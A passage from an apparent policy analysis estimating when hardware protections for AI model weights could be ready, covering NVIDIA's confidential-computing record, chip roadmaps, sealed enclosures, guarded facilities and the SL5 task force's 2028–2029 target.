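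A developer could start using an accelerator while its encryption engine was still being validated, though a government customer might have to wait for the certificate. Thiergart and colleagues require FIPS 140-3 Level 3 only for devices that encrypt traffic between sites. For other parts, they defer to existing US government rules, which call for validated cryptography in every component that supports it.

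Certification would probably take one to two years, roughly the gap between the introduction of IBM's 4758 and its Level 4 certificate. The queue is long, with 233 modules in laboratory testing in June 2026, and many vendors need to replace certificates that became historical that September. NIST's interim validations may shorten the wait.

### What NVIDIA's record suggests

NVIDIA added confidential computing to the H100 unusually quickly. Its engineers were able to request the hardware features late in the chip's development because much of the groundwork existed. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a protected memory region for decoded video, which stopped other parts of the chip from copying the frames elsewhere. The company had also adapted that idea into a partial confidential mode on the previous generation, Ampere, and tested it with Microsoft.

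NVIDIA announced general access to GPU confidential computing in April 2024, nine months after early access opened, having sped up the software and hardened the driver. That release covered only one GPU per virtual machine. Encrypted NVLink came with Blackwell, and protection for a whole rack came with Vera Rubin in the fall of 2026. Each extension of protection to more hardware took about one generation, or two years.

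NVIDIA also added other security features over several GPU generations. It says that Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware and countermeasures against fault injection, and that Hopper added the on-die root of trust.

The H100 is therefore a poor guide to how late a designer could add memory encryption. Its engineers reused an existing mechanism and left HBM in plaintext because they considered memory inside the package safe from common tools such as interposers. Encrypting Rubin's HBM traffic would take roughly 920 AES engines. These would affect the chip's area, power and memory timing, which designers have to settle early.

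Software also needs time after the chip ships. In a June talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed problems that NVIDIA still faced in attesting a Vera Rubin rack as one system. One was tying separate components together so that an attacker cannot relay or substitute one. TEE.fail exploited the lack of such a link.

### Which generations can still change?

NVIDIA publishes its plans years ahead. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company first named Rubin in June 2024, more than two years before it shipped, and in 2025 extended its roadmap to 2028. The newest entry is Feynman, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* lists for 2028.

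The last two columns of the table are inferences based on the assumptions that each chip tapes out 12 to 14 months before it ships, as Rubin did, and that new products ship in the second half of the year.

| Generation | Expected | Likely tapeout | Security changes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Shipping since fall 2026 | By August 2025 | Firmware, enclosure |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Mid to late 2026 | Firmware, enclosure |
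| Feynman | 2028 | Mid to late 2027 | Small additions that reuse existing circuits |
| Next architecture, unannounced | 2030, if the two-year pattern holds | Mid to late 2029 | Full redesign |

NVIDIA may have planned memory encryption for Feynman without announcing it. If it has not, Feynman's design is probably too far along to add it. The 2030 generation that follows would take two to three years to design, so its architects would need firm requirements by the end of 2027 at the latest. A feature that misses that generation would probably wait until 2032.

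Firmware changes might close some of the gap sooner. The Ascend-CC prototype put an accelerator in control of its own memory isolation without any hardware changes. If Rubin's hardware allows the same, NVIDIA could meet one of the SL5 draft's main requirements on chips it has already sold. The H100's nine months of refinement suggest that such a change would take one to two years in all. It would not protect plaintext in HBM.

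### How the routes compare in speed

| Route | Likely ready | Assumes | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody proofs | During 2027 | Operators and CPU makers cooperate | Machines under a hostile operator |
| Guarded facility for running models | 2028 to 2029 | Small site, finished model, honest owner | Insiders, altered parts |
| Guarded facility for training | 2029 to 2031 | Government support | Insiders, altered parts |
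| Sealed enclosures for existing GPUs | Late 2028 to mid-2031 | Chipmaker's help, workable cooling | Identity keys in fuses |
| New silicon | Late 2030 to 2035 | Requirements settled in 2027 | Compute circuits, unless also sealed |

Custody proofs are the fastest option because they need little new hardware. A key broker can already check a CPU against a list of known machines. The remaining work is to build reliable lists and release the tools for Intel's scheme, in which the operator signs for its own servers.

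A guarded building takes longer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a US government program lasting two to three years. It would start by studying whether existing government and commercial sites could be adapted. The Department of Defense or Department of Energy would then build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Nevo suggests that a pilot site could also house a model in an emergency, if the model turns out after training to need protection. Full-scale sites would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars.

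The two-to-three-year timeline is for a proposed program in which the White House would coordinate several agencies, so it is closer to a target than a forecast. A single company building a small site would avoid much of that coordination. RAND's later design for such sites uses existing technology, which makes 2028 plausible for the first site.

The enclosure estimate is 9 to 18 months to design a sealed tray with its cooling, 6 to 12 months to test it against attacks, and 6 to 12 months to manufacture and install it. The slow case adds a year of reliability trials, which could be shorter with more units. Showing that false alarms occur less than about once per enclosure per century takes some 300 enclosure-years of testing, which 1,200 sealed servers would accumulate in three months. But a three-month trial would reveal little about how seals, pumps and batteries age.

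An outside company could do some of this work without waiting for a new GPU. NVIDIA describes the rack design behind Vera Rubin as open source and says hundreds of suppliers build to it. A sealed tray would still need NVIDIA's firmware to erase the weights when an alarm goes off. Enclosures that only show evidence of tampering could arrive a year or so earlier, though they are better suited to treaty inspections than to protecting secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists such an enclosure as the first of its four development projects.

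### Production and the machines already installed

A successful new chip can ship in large numbers quickly. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was about 19% of NVIDIA's data center revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* had called the forecast the fastest ramp in the company's history. Assuming each GPU and its share of the rack cost $60,000, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost $6 billion, or 30% of Rubin's first-quarter sales. A developer near the front of the queue could therefore have a cluster of that size within months.

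Replacing everything else would take much longer. *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (Peddie, 2026) reports $1 trillion in orders for Blackwell and Rubin through 2027, and none of those machines will have the new protections. Old accelerators also stay valuable. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, renting an H100 cost more in May 2026 than several years earlier because demand has outgrown supply. If companies buy the last unprotected accelerators in 2030 and keep them for five years, those will run until about 2035.

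That need not delay protection for the most sensitive model, because its owner can refuse to load it on older machines. Until the new chips are common, though, the owner can't use most of the world's computing power for that model.

### What could change these dates

AI tools that write and check circuit designs could shorten design, the longest step. If they halved the fast case's 24 months of design, the total would fall from 45 months to 33 and the chips would arrive in about September 2029. Manufacturing takes at least a year after tapeout, and AI tools would shorten it much less. NVIDIA might also hold a finished feature for its next scheduled generation.

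Large buyers may have more influence than any regulator. James reports that NVIDIA dropped a stopgap design for Rubin Ultra after customers objected, which suggests that a few customers can change its plans. Thiergart and colleagues recommend writing security features into purchase contracts while the chipmaker is still designing the architecture. A company that orders its own chips can set requirements directly, as Google could for its TPUs.

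It is less clear that buyers will ask for tamper-resistant accelerators. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked deploying confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, above the sealed weight module. Developers may first push for better use of what they can already buy.

Government demand could help through a legal requirement. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill under which the Departments of Commerce and Defense would study additional safeguards for exported AI chips, including anti-tamper features. The government could then make them mandatory within two years. The bill is meant to control where chips go, so a feature that satisfied it might disable a smuggled GPU without keeping the model weights on it secret. Two years is also less than the time it takes to get a chip from architecture to shipment,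 so chipmakers might choose whatever they could add to an existing design.

Technology transfer could also save years, if the technology works at a GPU's size and heat. Nevo writes that the US government has anti-tamper technology it has been reluctant to share, and proposes licensing it to chip companies and paying for laboratories that attack AI hardware. Military purchasing alone probably could not drive the change. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that as long as foreign companies lead in manufacturing, the Pentagon cannot get a chip that is both "trusted" and the most advanced.

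Scarce factory capacity, however, discourages chip designers from adding tamper resistance. According to CNAS, company leaders consistently cite chip manufacturing as the limit on their expansion plans. When buyers want every chip a factory can make, a designer has little reason to use silicon for encryption or delay a product for another round of attack tests.

### Compared with the SL5 Task Force's dates

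The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Six months is shorter than every hardware step on the critical path except the fastest installation. A developer could meet that deadline only if the building, vetted staff and accelerators were already in place, and Thiergart and colleagues say nobody can add these capabilities at short notice.

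Guarded facilities could plausibly meet the target for running finished models, and sealed trays might meet it if work on them started soon and went well. New silicon would miss the target by about nine months even in the fast case, though halving the design time would bring it to about September 2029, only just in time. Thiergart and colleagues seem aware of this problem, since they list as an open question whether accelerators that satisfy the draft will be available in time.

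The target matters because the task force mainly expects to protect a developer close to automating AI research. The draft cites OpenAI's forecast of automated researchers by 2028. If that is right, the first ones will run on Blackwell, Rubin or early Feynman machines, and their owners will have to make up for the chips' lack of tamper resistance with guards, isolated networks and limits on outgoing data.
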